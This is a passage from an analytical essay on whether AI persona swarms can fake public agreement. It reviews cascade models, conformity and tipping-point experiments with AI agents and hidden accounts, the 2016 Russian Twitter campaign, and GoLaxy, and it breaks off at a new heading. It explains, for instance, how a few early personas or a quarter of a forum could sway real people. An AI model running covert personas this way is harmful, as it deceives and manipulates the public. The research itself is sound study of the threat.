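The last column describes a swarm whose personas all follow one instruction, so it is worth one voice at most. The first column is perhaps more worrying, because it could describe real people. Nobody comparing two neighbours' opinions would notice a correlation of 0.05, but it means the crowd is worth at most 20 independent voices, however many people join it.

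Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's assumption of independence fails if all the jurors rely on a single body of evidence. A larger jury is then more likely to reach the verdict that the evidence supports, but this doesn't help if the evidence is misleading.

Correlation makes the crowd's average less precise, but it doesn't determine whether the average will be too high or too low. An operator usually wants to push the average in a particular direction, and statisticians call the resulting error bias. If a campaign gets 20% of residents to raise their guesses by 10 points, the average rises by 2 points, whatever the size of the crowd. In a larger crowd, random errors cancel out more fully but the 2-point error remains, so the wrong figure looks more precise. On a question that divides people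 51 to 49, a shift of this size could reverse the result.

People's opinions were often not independent long before AI. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the premise of independence "notoriously violated". If the town's 100 real residents all read the same local newspaper, and this gives their opinions a correlation of 0.05, those opinions carry about as much information as those of 17 independent people. Their 60–40 split then justifies odds of roughly 4 to 1 on B, rather than 3,300 to 1. A swarm can destroy only the information the crowd already had, so its harm depends partly on whether online opinion was ever informative.

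### How two fake accounts could start a cascade

The newcomer read all the posts at once. When people decide one after another, far fewer fakes might be enough. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can all end up copying the first few who chose. Economists call this an information cascade.

Suppose the 100 residents announce their choices in turn. Each has some private information that points to the cheaper plan 60% of the time, and each can see what earlier residents chose but not why. The first resident follows her own information. If the second resident's information points the other way, the evidence is tied, and he follows his own. If the first two both choose A, the third should choose A too, even if his own information favours B, because two opinions outweigh one. The fourth can't learn anything from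 the third, who would have chosen A regardless, so she is in the same position he was, as is everyone after her.

A cascade begins once one plan is two choices ahead, and in this version of the model the residents settle on the wrong plan about 31% of the time. If the same 100 people had decided privately and then voted, they would have failed to choose the right plan only 3% of the time. The residents had the information to choose correctly, but most of it stayed hidden because people who copied others didn't reveal what they knew. *A normative theory of luck* describes how popularity can come to reflect "self-reinforcing expressed beliefs" that are no longer connected to what people privately believe.

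An operator whose personas chose first would need only two. Both would choose A, and all 100 real residents would follow, including the 60 whose own information favoured B.

Cascades of this kind are fragile, however. The followers add no information to the two opinions at the start, so one good piece of public evidence, such as an engineer's costing of both plans, can overturn even a long cascade. People on a forum can also explain their reasons, and don't have to speak in a fixed order. Stubbornness helps too, because a resident who overrates her own information will reveal it to everyone else. A swarm would have an advantage over two lone accounts, because it could add what looked like fresh support whenever the cascade began to weaken.

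### Does influence make a crowd less accurate?

If independence were strictly necessary, any conversation between citizens would threaten their collective judgement. Two experiments that tested this appear to disagree.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times, earning money for answers close to the truth. Between answers they saw the group's average, each member's answer or nothing. One of the researchers, Frank Schweitzer, later coauthored the *Science* article on swarms.

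When the students saw one another's answers, their estimates drew closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, so someone relying on that range would have been more likely to miss it. Yet the students grew more confident. This resembles a milder form of the newcomer's problem, in which agreement grows without a matching gain in knowledge.

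The word "undermine" in the title can mislead, because the crowd's error fell slightly rather than rising. If diversity falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the diversity prediction theorem implies that the average individual error must also fall. A later reanalysis of the data, which Becker cites, confirmed that individual students had become more accurate. Influence therefore helped the group's members, but the group as a whole gained little except confidence.

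The choice of average also affected the results. The students' ordinary average for the number of murders was 838, more than four times the true figure of 198, because a few guesses were enormous. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which large numbers distort less, and got 174. They also had to remove a few absurdly large answers that students seemed to have entered for fun, in some cases to see how far they could move the average. One person can distort an ordinary average this way, whether as a joke or as part of a campaign.

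Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published the contrasting experiment in 2017, and Becker describes it in his dissertation. They recruited 1,360 people to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Most joined networks of 40. Everyone in the decentralised networks had the same number of connections, while in the centralised ones, one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. After making a first estimate, participants twice saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to and revised their own.

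Diversity fell by 43% in the decentralised networks, much as it had in other studies. But the average individual error fell by 23% and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. People who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved very little, and their group average didn't improve at all.

The groups improved because people who were already close to the truth changed their answers less, while others moved towards them. A second experiment in the dissertation, on financial forecasts, didn't reproduce the improvement in the group's average, although individual forecasters became more accurate. The gain for individuals therefore looks more dependable than the gain for the group.

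People in the centralised networks followed the person in the middle. The error of the group's average fell by 43% if that person's first estimate lay in the direction of the truth, and rose by 19% if it lay the other way. The participants didn't know the shape of their network, so they couldn't tell that one person was influencing so many of them.

An operator with thousands of personas would resemble that person, except that Becker's central participants were chosen by chance and were trying to be right, while the operator would have picked the direction in advance. The mechanism that helped the decentralised groups would also help the operator. In Becker's experiment, stubborn participants tended to be accurate, but personas would be stubborn because the operator had made them so. Under the simple averaging model that Becker uses, if one participant never changes their answer and everyone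 else keeps averaging, the whole connected group eventually arrives at that participant's answer.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments, including these two, with 2,885 people in total, to try to reconcile the conflicting results. It found that no network structure is always best. If first estimates cluster evenly, equal influence works better. If a few people make wild guesses, giving one person extra influence can help, because a randomly chosen person probably isn't one of the wild guessers. This is no reassurance about swarms, because their operators aren't chosen at random.

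Schroeder and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that crowd wisdom depends critically on independence. People can influence one another and become more accurate, and Becker also cites a study in which small groups that talked a question over did better than large crowds of independent individuals. These experiments show a risk in concentrating influence in one place. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. This makes the case against swarms more precise without weakening it, because a swarm is a highly centralised source that looks decentralised.

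The encouraging results also come from estimates of quantities, where two people who are wrong in opposite directions can meet near the truth. There is no midpoint between "plan A is cheaper" and "plan B is cheaper". Becker reviewed the research on such either-or beliefs and found models but no experiments on whether this simple kind of exchange improves a group's accuracy. In the models, groups tend to settle on whatever most people believed at the start. Once the 50 personas have joined the town's forum, most people would appear to believe that plan A is cheaper.

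### How a minority can change a convention

Some kinds of agreement have nothing to do with accuracy. It doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on, as long as they all choose the same one. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how many determined people it takes to change a convention like this. Schroeder and colleagues cite the experiment when they warn that swarms could "tip norms into action" and so speed up antidemocratic behaviour. Andrea Baronchelli co-wrote both papers.

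Centola and colleagues divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired people at random, showed both the same photograph of a face and asked them to name it. Each pair earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the total, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% or more, between 72% and 100% of the others switched to it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

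One explanation comes from the researchers' model, in which people remember roughly their last dozen encounters and use the name that would have matched most often. Someone who happens to meet several confederates in a short time switches to the new name, which makes it slightly more common for everyone else. Below the threshold, these converts drift back to the old name, but above it they convert others faster than they switch back.

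A swarm could make up a quarter of a small community far more easily than a quarter of a country. On a forum with 80 regular members, 27 added personas would be enough. A swarm might need even fewer if its personas posted more often than real members did, because the model's outcome depends on how often people encounter the new convention. Centola and colleagues suggest studying covert accounts, and give the example of people who pose as ordinary users on Chinese social media to steer discussion on the government's behalf.

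There are good reasons to doubt that the 25% figure applies to politics, and the researchers say they don't expect it to be universal. Their participants had no attachment to the old name and lost money whenever they failed to match. But a voter who changes her mind about abortion to fit in with a forum gives up something she cares about. When the researchers adjusted their model so that people favoured the existing convention, the minority had to be only marginally larger, but this was a calculation, not an experiment. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports simulations in which a new behaviour failed to spread when fewer than 19% of people were committed to it. Between 19% and 25%, the outcome depended on the kinds of people in the rest of the population.

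Political disputes also have committed people on more than one side, whereas nobody in the experiment was committed to the old name. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* describes a model with two rival committed groups. If one group is large enough, the tipping point disappears, and the other group gains ground only gradually as it adds members. Norms that few people feel strongly about, such as how rude people may be in a particular forum, are therefore a more plausible target for a swarm than the main divisions between parties.

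### When there is no right answer

Much of politics is not about facts. Once the town knows what each plan costs, it may still have to decide whether to repair the pipes this year or build a new school. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that jury theorems assume one of the options is objectively correct. Someone who thinks some political choices really are better than others can still apply the theorems to them, but someone who sees the choice as a clash of preferences can't say that the fake residents have made the town less accurate.

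Independence is also a strange ideal for this kind of discussion, because citizens argue in order to influence one another. A parent's account of an overcrowded classroom may rightly change the mind of someone who has no children. If a persona makes an argument for the school, it is as good as the same argument from a real parent, and a reader can judge it without knowing who wrote it. But she does need to know who wrote "my daughter has lessons in a corridor", because that testimony is worthless if the writer has no daughter.

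The count of residents was evidence about the pipes in the choice between A and B, but in the choice between pipes and a school it is evidence of what people's neighbours want. Many citizens and councillors think that this should affect the outcome even if it doesn't change their own preference. A resident who would rather have the school may accept the pipes as a fair compromise because most of the town seems to want them. If 50 of those people don't exist, the operator has misled her about the fact that made the compromise seem fair.

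## Do people change their views when AI personas agree with one another?

The majorities in the classic conformity experiments were human accomplices or panels of lights, and the fake residents in the town's forum existed only in a calculation. Researchers have begun putting people in conversations with groups of AI agents. Most tell participants that the agents are AI, which a swarm's operator would not do.

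### A chat with three agents

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people in Britain and the United States chat with three agents running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Each person discussed one question of fact and one question of value, such as a policy preference. They rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, and answered again over four rounds of chat.

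The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. In the majority group, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. In the minority group, one agent disagreed and the other two supported the participant. The last group began like the minority group, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth, so that all three agents ended up disagreeing with the participant.

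On questions of fact, opinions moved furthest and fastest when people faced a majority from the start. At different points in the chat, these people had moved 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations further than people who faced a growing majority, a medium to large difference. People who faced a lone dissenter moved least. The constant majority also raised people's confidence quickly. The growing majority raised it later, but by the end people in that group were 0.77 standard deviations more confident than those who faced a lone dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when the information hasn't changed.

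The effects were smaller and less consistent on questions of value than on questions of fact. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that views moved about seven points less on average.

This supports the *Science* article's claim that fake agreement misleads people who treat agreement as evidence. It gives less support to the article's other claim, about norms, which Baronchelli stressed in his comments to City St George's. But this kind of experiment is poorly suited to detecting pressure to fit in, because people don't risk a friendship when they disagree with a chatbot. Personas that passed for neighbours could apply pressure that three labelled agents can't. People may also give in on a question of fact just to avoid standing out, as some of Asch's students did.

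Some participants became surer of their original opinion after checking what the agents told them, and others went back and forth. When the agents sounded repetitive, unresponsive or scripted, people often concluded that the agents were coordinating to pressure them, and resisted. Some people in the minority group dismissed their two supporters as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. Participants were also suspicious of agents that changed sides without explaining why.

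These reactions are encouraging, but the agents were clumsy. A swarm that varied its tone and adapted to people's replies should be harder to recognise as a coordinated group.

The results for opinion are also less clear than they look, because they include movement in either direction. When the researchers accounted for direction in their model, the overall difference between the constant and the growing majority fell just short of statistical significance. Three agents who all disagree with a participant will probably also give more counterarguments than one, so some participants may have responded to the arguments, although Lee and Lee describe agreement as having an effect "independent of content".

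### The same arguments from more agents

*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the effect of agreement from that of arguments by showing people bots' answers without reasons. At Heidelberg University, 72 students answered 23 general-knowledge questions and gave their opinions on six economic policies. They then answered again after seeing the answers of three bots with names and faces. The instructions made it clear that the three were bots.

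On the knowledge questions, the students' average conformity rate was 63.4%. This is the share of possible switches to the bots' answer that students made, minus the share of possible switches away from it that they made. On the policies, they moved an average of 22.9% of the way towards the bots' position, or just under half a point when the bots were two points away on the five-point scale. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, but the pattern resembles Lee and Lee's.

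Following the bots could have been a sensible choice, since the students earned money for correct answers and may have assumed that a bot knew more geography than they did. Those who had done worst on their own conformed most. The students also had only ten seconds per question the second time, half as long as before, which made copying more tempting.

The label seems to have made little lasting impression. When the researchers later asked the students to describe the others in their group, 90% didn't call them bots, and some described their personalities or politics. No group of students saw only one bot, so the experiment can't show whether three bots had more influence than one would have.

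Song, Tan and colleagues made that comparison in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024). They had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, all identified as AI. The researchers wrote the arguments in advance and used the same ones for everybody, either giving them all to one agent or dividing them among several. GPT-4 added only brief responses to what the participant had written. The agents agreed with each person on one topic and disagreed on the other.

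When the agents disagreed with participants, those who talked to three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who heard the same arguments from one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. Participants who talked to three agents also reported more pressure to agree, and some said they wanted to belong to the group. So people can feel some pressure to fit in even with software, although Lee and Lee found little sign that this pressure changed opinions on questions of value.

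Five agents persuaded people no more than three did. Asch similarly found that increasing a majority beyond three people added little to conformity. More people in the five-agent group rejected the agents' arguments and moved further from the agents' position. But when the agents agreed with a participant, five made the participant's opinion more extreme than three did.

This is the best evidence so far that agreement among AI agents can persuade people beyond the arguments the agents give, but it is weak. Each group had only about 30 people, and the number of agents made a difference on video games but not on self-driving cars. Two topics are too few to be sure, but this difference would fit Lee and Lee's result, because whether violent games make young people violent is a question of fact, while whether to allow self-driving cars is partly a question of values.

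People who know that three agents are AI have a good reason to count them as one. As Song and colleagues point out, it is easy to run several agents on the same data, so their number is not evidence that they are right. If three labelled agents still have more influence than one, three hidden agents probably would too, but the effect could be larger or smaller. People might trust an agent more on a question of geography if they knew it was AI, but they would be more likely to trust it about whether the tap water smells if they thought it was a person who could smell it.

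Platforms can also increase a majority's influence by showing users how large it is. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated discussion threads and found that displaying the percentage of commenters who agreed increased conformity beyond the effect of reading the comments. If a platform counted personas as commenters, its statistics would make a fake majority look official. But in polarised threads, written AI summaries made opinion look more balanced than it was and reduced opinion change.

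### When people think the accounts are human

In *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, Lu, Lim and Yin (2025) asked 176 Americans to judge whether political news stories were real or fake. Participants first read comments presented as coming from earlier participants, even when GPT-4o had written them. One group saw three comments written by people. Another saw those and three more by GPT-4o. The last group saw the three human comments, each with a reply by GPT-4o. GPT-4o always called real stories fake and fake stories real.

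The researchers measured how well people told real stories from fake ones by subtracting the percentage of fake stories they called real from the percentage of real stories they called real. Someone who believed 70% of the real stories and 40% of the fake ones would score 30. The AI comments lowered this score by 0.61 standard deviations and the AI replies by 0.73. Both also made people less willing to share real news, but neither changed their willingness to share fake news. The AI mainly harmed people's judgement of stories that conflicted with their own politics.

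These are substantial effects, and participants had no reason to suspect a campaign. But Lu and colleagues chose stories that people found hard to judge. In a pilot test, people working alone judged most of them correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. People in the two AI groups also read six messages instead of three, and nobody read the same false arguments from a single account. The experiment therefore shows that hidden AI comments can mislead people, but not that they do so because they seem to come from many people.

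The effect may not depend on AI either. *Power of the Crowd*, which draws on more than 170,000 observations from Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, reports that social media users can damage the credibility of true news by wrongly "correcting" it. AI makes such comments cheaper to produce, whether or not it makes them more persuasive.

Participants in that news experiment encountered the fake commenters briefly and gave their answers straight away. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of engagement and partisan influence campaigns*, built a private social network, Magpie Social, where 311 Americans talked mainly about transgender rights, climate change, AI, and Israel and Palestine for at least half an hour a day over three days. The researchers ran the experiment in three different weeks, with different people each time. They didn't interfere in one week, and in each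 of the other two they controlled six accounts, which posted right-wing talking points in one week and left-wing ones in the other. They had written the posts in advance, so this wasn't a test of AI, but the accounts did hide that the same people controlled them.

The day after the conversations ended, people from the week with a right-wing campaign were 1.32 points further right on a 100-point scale than people from the week without a campaign, after adjusting for their earlier beliefs. The left-wing campaign had no detectable effect.

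The right-wing accounts also affected how participants saw the public. Participants came to see themselves as slightly further left compared with other Americans, which suggests they now thought the country was more right-wing. Schroeder and colleagues' argument implies that a fake crowd would have this effect. But the researchers found no significant correlation between changes in how participants saw the public and changes in their own beliefs. PsyPost's *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus* reports an earlier experiment that did link the two. The manipulated blog comments in that experiment all took one side, so the apparent majority was much easier to see.

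The Magpie campaigns were weak imitations of an AI swarm. The six accounts wrote 100 posts in a week when people wrote more than 2,000, and the accounts never replied to anyone or liked a post. A swarm would do both, so it might have more influence.

However, even the small effect that Alister and colleagues found is uncertain, because each version of the experiment had only one community. Salganik's music experiment showed how differently identical communities can develop by chance. The right-wing effect would no longer be statistically significant if the belief changes of people in the same week had a correlation of only 0.01, which one talkative participant could produce.

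### Bots on real platforms

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to Reddit users from two accounts, one that looked like an ordinary person's and one that was plainly a bot. An award is a badge that appears below a post or comment. Each came with a message that praised the user's logic, empathy or integrity, or explained that the user had won a lottery.

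Across 2,442 cases, including a control group that got nothing, the awards didn't lead people to write more over the next 12 hours. People who won a lottery run by the bot wrote less than those who received no award. That result could be a fluke, because the researchers didn't correct for making many comparisons. Users were more likely to send a private reply to the human-looking account than to the bot.

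Oda and colleagues think their results may show that people resist simple manipulation, though not necessarily schemes that imitate conversation. But the experiment provides little evidence about synthetic consensus either way. It tested compliments from one account, which are very different from agreement among a crowd. It also avoided political forums and measured how people behaved on the platform, not what they believed.

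A study of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, is more relevant to how a swarm could make a topic look popular. According to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), Yang Gao and two colleagues analysed more than 106,000 posts on Weibo, where a bot called CommentRobot comments on users' posts. A comment from the bot led to 23% more comments and 11% more likes. People often replied to other human users instead of to the bot.

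Like the fake up-votes in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, the bot attracted real activity, which later readers could take as a sign of popularity. So an operator might need personas mainly to start conversations that real people continue. However, the people who received the comments didn't post more often, and the results are about engagement, not opinions.

### More voices or more messages?

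Suppose one campaign uses a single account and another uses ten, and every account posts once a day. A reader who sees every post will read ten times as many from the larger campaign. If the larger campaign changes her mind, the reason could be that ten people seem to agree, that she has read the message ten times, or that one post made an especially good argument. The larger campaign may also reach people who would never have seen the smaller one.

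To find out whether additional accounts make a campaign more persuasive, researchers have to compare campaigns that use different numbers of accounts but whose messages people see equally often. Ideally, the campaigns should also make the same arguments.

The answer affects how new the danger is. If ten accounts persuade people only because they post ten times as much as one, the swarm just spreads messages more effectively than older botnets did. If they persuade people more than a single account does with the same total number of posts, then faking independent voices has an effect of its own.

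The table shows how far the experiments on AI agents and hidden accounts deal with this problem.

| Experiment | Groups compared | Did people know? | Same number of campaign messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee | Three opposing agents or one | Yes | Probably not |
| Song and colleagues | One, three or five agents | Yes | Yes, the same arguments |
| Lu and colleagues | Three AI messages or none | No | No |
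| Alister and colleagues | Six controlled accounts or none | No | No |

The experiment about open land in New Jersey did not involve AI, but it is useful here because it compared hearing an opinion from one person with hearing it equally often from three. Repetition by one person accounted for more than half of the apparent influence of three people on students' estimates of public support.

More exposure doesn't always help a campaign. National Affairs quotes the abstract of a paper on how people react to corporate wrongdoing, based on five experiments with 3,939 people. The theory is that repetition could make people less critical by dulling their emotional response. Hearing the news from several sources could make them more critical, because it suggests that many others are paying attention. Repetition could therefore weaken a campaign that relied on outrage, while extra accounts could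 strengthen it.

*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) kept the number of campaign messages fixed, but it tested AI agents rather than people. In each of 448 simulated trials, 12 agents with different personas posted and voted on a small social platform for six rounds, discussing technology policy questions such as whether platforms should label AI content.

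A single account ran a campaign in 112 of the trials, and four accounts ran one together in another 112. In both cases, from the second round onwards, every agent's feed contained one campaign post and four posts from ordinary agents. Each campaign therefore got 60 views, one from each of the 12 agents in each of five rounds. The other trials had no campaign and tested the effect of the feed itself. A feed of popular posts made the agents' wording slightly more alike, which doesn't mean they agreed more.

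The researchers scored the agents' opinions from −3 to +3. In the main set of models, four accounts moved the agents 0.057 points further than one account did. In a set of larger models, four accounts moved them 0.040 points less. Neither difference was statistically significant, so Usman and Williamson found no reliable advantage for four accounts over one at equal exposure. Their results also make a large advantage unlikely for these agents, since the upper end of the uncertainty range was 0.125 points, about 2% of the scale's full range.

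People might respond quite differently from the simulated agents. The simulation had no emotions, friendships or long-term relationships, and its agents ran on small models that anyone can download. Language models imitate some human responses to a majority, but a simulated reader has no neighbours whose good opinion it could lose. Usman and Williamson themselves write that "human-platform claims require human evidence".

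The design also gave apparent agreement little chance to influence even AI agents. An agent saw only one campaign post at a time, among four ordinary ones, so the four campaign accounts never appeared together as a majority. This was a reasonable test of whether dividing a fixed number of posts among more accounts helps a campaign, but it didn't test the effect of a thread where one operator runs most of the accounts.

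Outside an experiment, an operator has no reason to keep the number of messages people see fixed. Users can easily mute one account that posts fifty times in an hour, and a platform may restrict it, so extra accounts could help the campaign reach more people. A swarm could still do harm by reaching people more often, even if separate voices didn't make each message more persuasive.

### The experiment still missing

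To test synthetic consensus directly, researchers would hide AI personas among real people, vary the number of personas while keeping exposure the same, and check later whether any changes in opinion lasted. Earlier studies have shown that most of these steps are practical. *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024) describes debates about the best diet between three people and three AI agents, in which the people learned about the agents only afterwards.

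*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which a bot joined ten-minute group conversations and introduced arguments that nobody had mentioned. The researchers presented the bot as an ordinary participant in some groups and as AI in others. This shows that researchers can vary what people know about an agent in a live conversation, but the experiments used a single bot, which can't form a majority.

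The missing experiment might use many small forums, each with 20 real members discussing a local planning question on which few people have a settled view. Each forum with a campaign would receive the same 30 posts, written so that any of the personas could plausibly have posted them. In some of these forums one persona would post them all, and in others three or ten would divide them. Other forums would have no campaign. Every member would have to see every post, because a ranking system that promoted the more popular personas would make exposure unequal again.

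A person who posts 30 times may seem obsessive, while ten people who post three times each seem normal. If the single persona failed to persuade readers, they might have discounted its posts because they all came from one source, or they might have found the persona annoying. Repeating the comparison with far fewer posts would help to distinguish these explanations.

The researchers should ask for people's private opinions, look at what they say in public, and ask how many other members they think agree. Someone who changes only her public statements is probably trying to fit in, while someone who also changes her private opinion may have taken the crowd's agreement as evidence. Asking people directly would be better than having AI judge their opinions from their posts. When Usman and Williamson had two AI judges classify their simulated agents' positions on a piece of misinformation, the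 judges agreed only 43.6% of the time.

Some forums could also label the personas as AI. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, discuss labels for cyborg propaganda, in which real people post coordinated AI-written messages from their own accounts. They ask whether labels make these messages less persuasive or make people distrust all political speech. They also suggest that a message from a friend might keep its influence even when the reader knows AI wrote it.

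The experiment would need about 3,100 people for its four unlabelled conditions, not many more than took part in the larger of the two experiments with the argument bot. If everyone's answers were independent, about 390 people in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is in the middle of the range for campaigns about scientific consensus. But people on the same forum influence one another, so their answers would be correlated. With 20 people per forum and a correlation of 0.05, the number needed is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, which comes to about 39 forums, or 780 people, for each condition.

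Some people would drop out before a later survey, so the researchers would have to recruit more than that. Alister and colleagues recruited 480 people for a one-week study, and 311 finished it. A follow-up after a month would probably lose more, but researchers need one to judge how serious the effect is. An opinion change that faded within days could still matter if it came just before an election, but it would be weak support for the warning that swarms could gradually change a community's norms.

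## Are AI swarms already faking public agreement?

Nobody has run that experiment, but governments and companies have run their own campaigns, and investigators have exposed some of them. The best evidence on whether such a campaign changed anyone's mind comes from one that predates generative AI, which Schroeder and colleagues use as their point of comparison.

### The campaign of 2016

In the months before the 2016 US election, staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on Twitter. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) followed 1,496 American users through the campaign. They surveyed them more than once and collected the posts in their feeds to compare changes in each person's views with how much Russian material that person might have seen.

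Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the Russian operation's posts in their feeds over eight months, but that 10% of users accounted for 98% of the exposure and 1% for most of it. In the final month, an average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organisations. The median feed contained none. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the operation mainly reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

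The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. They could rule out a link stronger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of the 18 outcomes on issues and polarisation. They didn't examine turnout separately, but one measure combined staying at home with switching candidates, and they found no meaningful link there either.

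Eady and colleagues could still have missed a small effect, like the weaker ones from campaigns about scientific consensus. Their study also covered only one platform and did not randomly assign people to see Russian posts. It did not measure what people thought other Americans believed, which a fake consensus would probably change first. Eady and colleagues add that news of the operation may have damaged faith in elections even if the posts persuaded nobody.

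Schroeder and colleagues think AI could lift the limits that human staff faced. It would certainly make posts cheaper to produce. But nine times as many Russian posts, enough to match the politicians, would have made little difference if they had gone to the same few strong Republicans. To have a larger effect, a swarm would have to enter communities that the Russian staff never reached and persuade the people there.

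Persuasion is the harder part, because even legitimate campaigns with real supporters struggle to change minds. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted advertisements about immigration and LGBTQ policy shifted views by about 0.01 standard deviations, a result that lack of staff can't explain. The idea that personas posing as neighbours would persuade people when advertisements don't is an inference from what the technology can do and from short experiments. Nobody has compared a human-run campaign with an AI-run one on the same public.

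### A ladder with four levels

People use "AI swarm" for everything from a propagandist with a chatbot to software that runs a campaign by itself. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, by Schroeder, Kunst and 13 others, separates these cases into four levels. The tap water complaints can illustrate each level.

1. **AI-assisted writing.** A person asks a language model for forty complaints about the water and posts them.
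2. **Coordinated personas.** Forty accounts have their own names and ways of writing, but people largely direct what they say.
3. **Adaptive campaigns.** Agents see which complaints get replies, change their messages or targets, and coordinate across accounts with less supervision.
4. **Goal-revising swarms.** Agents that somebody has told to discredit the water company drop the smell, decide to attack the company's finances instead, and divide up the new work among themselves.

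The paper treats the fourth level as speculative. Swarms, as the paper defines them, begin around the third level, because the agents must respond to events and keep the campaign going together.

Schroeder and Kunst, who led the original warning, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. Their finding carries some weight because they have no obvious reason to overlook examples that would support their warning. It doesn't rule out small swarms, partly autonomous ones, or ones that nobody has identified.

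### The essay's four examples

Marcus and colleagues offered four pieces of evidence that the danger was already emerging. All four are real, but they mostly fall below the third level.

The first is the Russian bot farm. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 accounts on X and seized two internet domains. According to court documents, an editor at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had organised the development of software for creating fake people. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led an organisation whose members had access to the software. One of these fake people, "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis, posted a video in which Vladimir Putin said that parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania were gifts from the Russian forces that had driven out the Nazis.

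The software used AI to create the profiles, and the operators used them to promote their messages, which fits the second level. The department did not describe any agents that learned from people's reactions, or estimate how many people the posts reached or persuaded. X had found and suspended a significant number of the accounts before the government acted. One profile, supposedly of a man in Minneapolis, shared Putin's views on Polish territory, which isn't a very convincing imitation of local opinion.

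The second example is the estimate that about one in five accounts or posts in major online conversations is automated. It comes from *What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025), which compared bots with humans in discussions of global events. Bots tended to use features that are easy to automate, such as extra hashtags, while humans more often did things that required following a conversation, such as replying in a thread.

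A bot in this sense is an automated account. It doesn't need a language model or a false identity, and might post earthquake warnings under its own name. Bots with different owners also don't create a fake consensus. In the town's forum, 50 personas could reverse the apparent majority because one operator had put them all on the same side. Fifty unrelated bots, some advertising shoes and some supporting each plan, would have had much less effect.

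Estimates of this kind also depend on how well software can recognise bots. If 14% of accounts are automated, a detector that catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the humans would report that about 20% are bots. A detector could also undercount, because a persona that replies fluently and avoids hashtags would look human. So the true number of AI personas could be higher or lower than the figure of one in five.

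### What GoLaxy promised

The essay's examples also include GoLaxy, a Beijing company. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, received a link in April 2025 to a trove of documents in Mandarin. Goldstein and Benson published an archive of them in *The GoLaxy Documents* as evidence that the company harvests data, profiles individuals and spreads AI-driven propaganda.

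According to Defense One (2025), a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, though nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls the company directly. The researchers said GoLaxy had used a system called GoPro to run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. In their paper on cyborg propaganda, Kunst and colleagues date the campaigns to Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024.

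Much of the evidence for what GoLaxy's system can do comes from the company itself. A New York Times report preserved by the AI Incident Database says that GoLaxy privately claimed it could reshape public opinion for the Chinese government. A company that hopes to sell propaganda software to a government has good reason to make that claim. Benson (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, is similarly cautious about GoLaxy's clients, writing that the firm "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military.

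If the system really profiles people and adjusts its personas to them with little supervision, it could belong on the third level. But the documents are better evidence of what the company wanted to build and sell than of how independently its personas operated. The Hong Kong campaign took place two years before the release of ChatGPT, so we can learn little from it about current language models. Neither campaign comes with measurements of public opinion that could support a claim to have changed it.

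### A thousand phones

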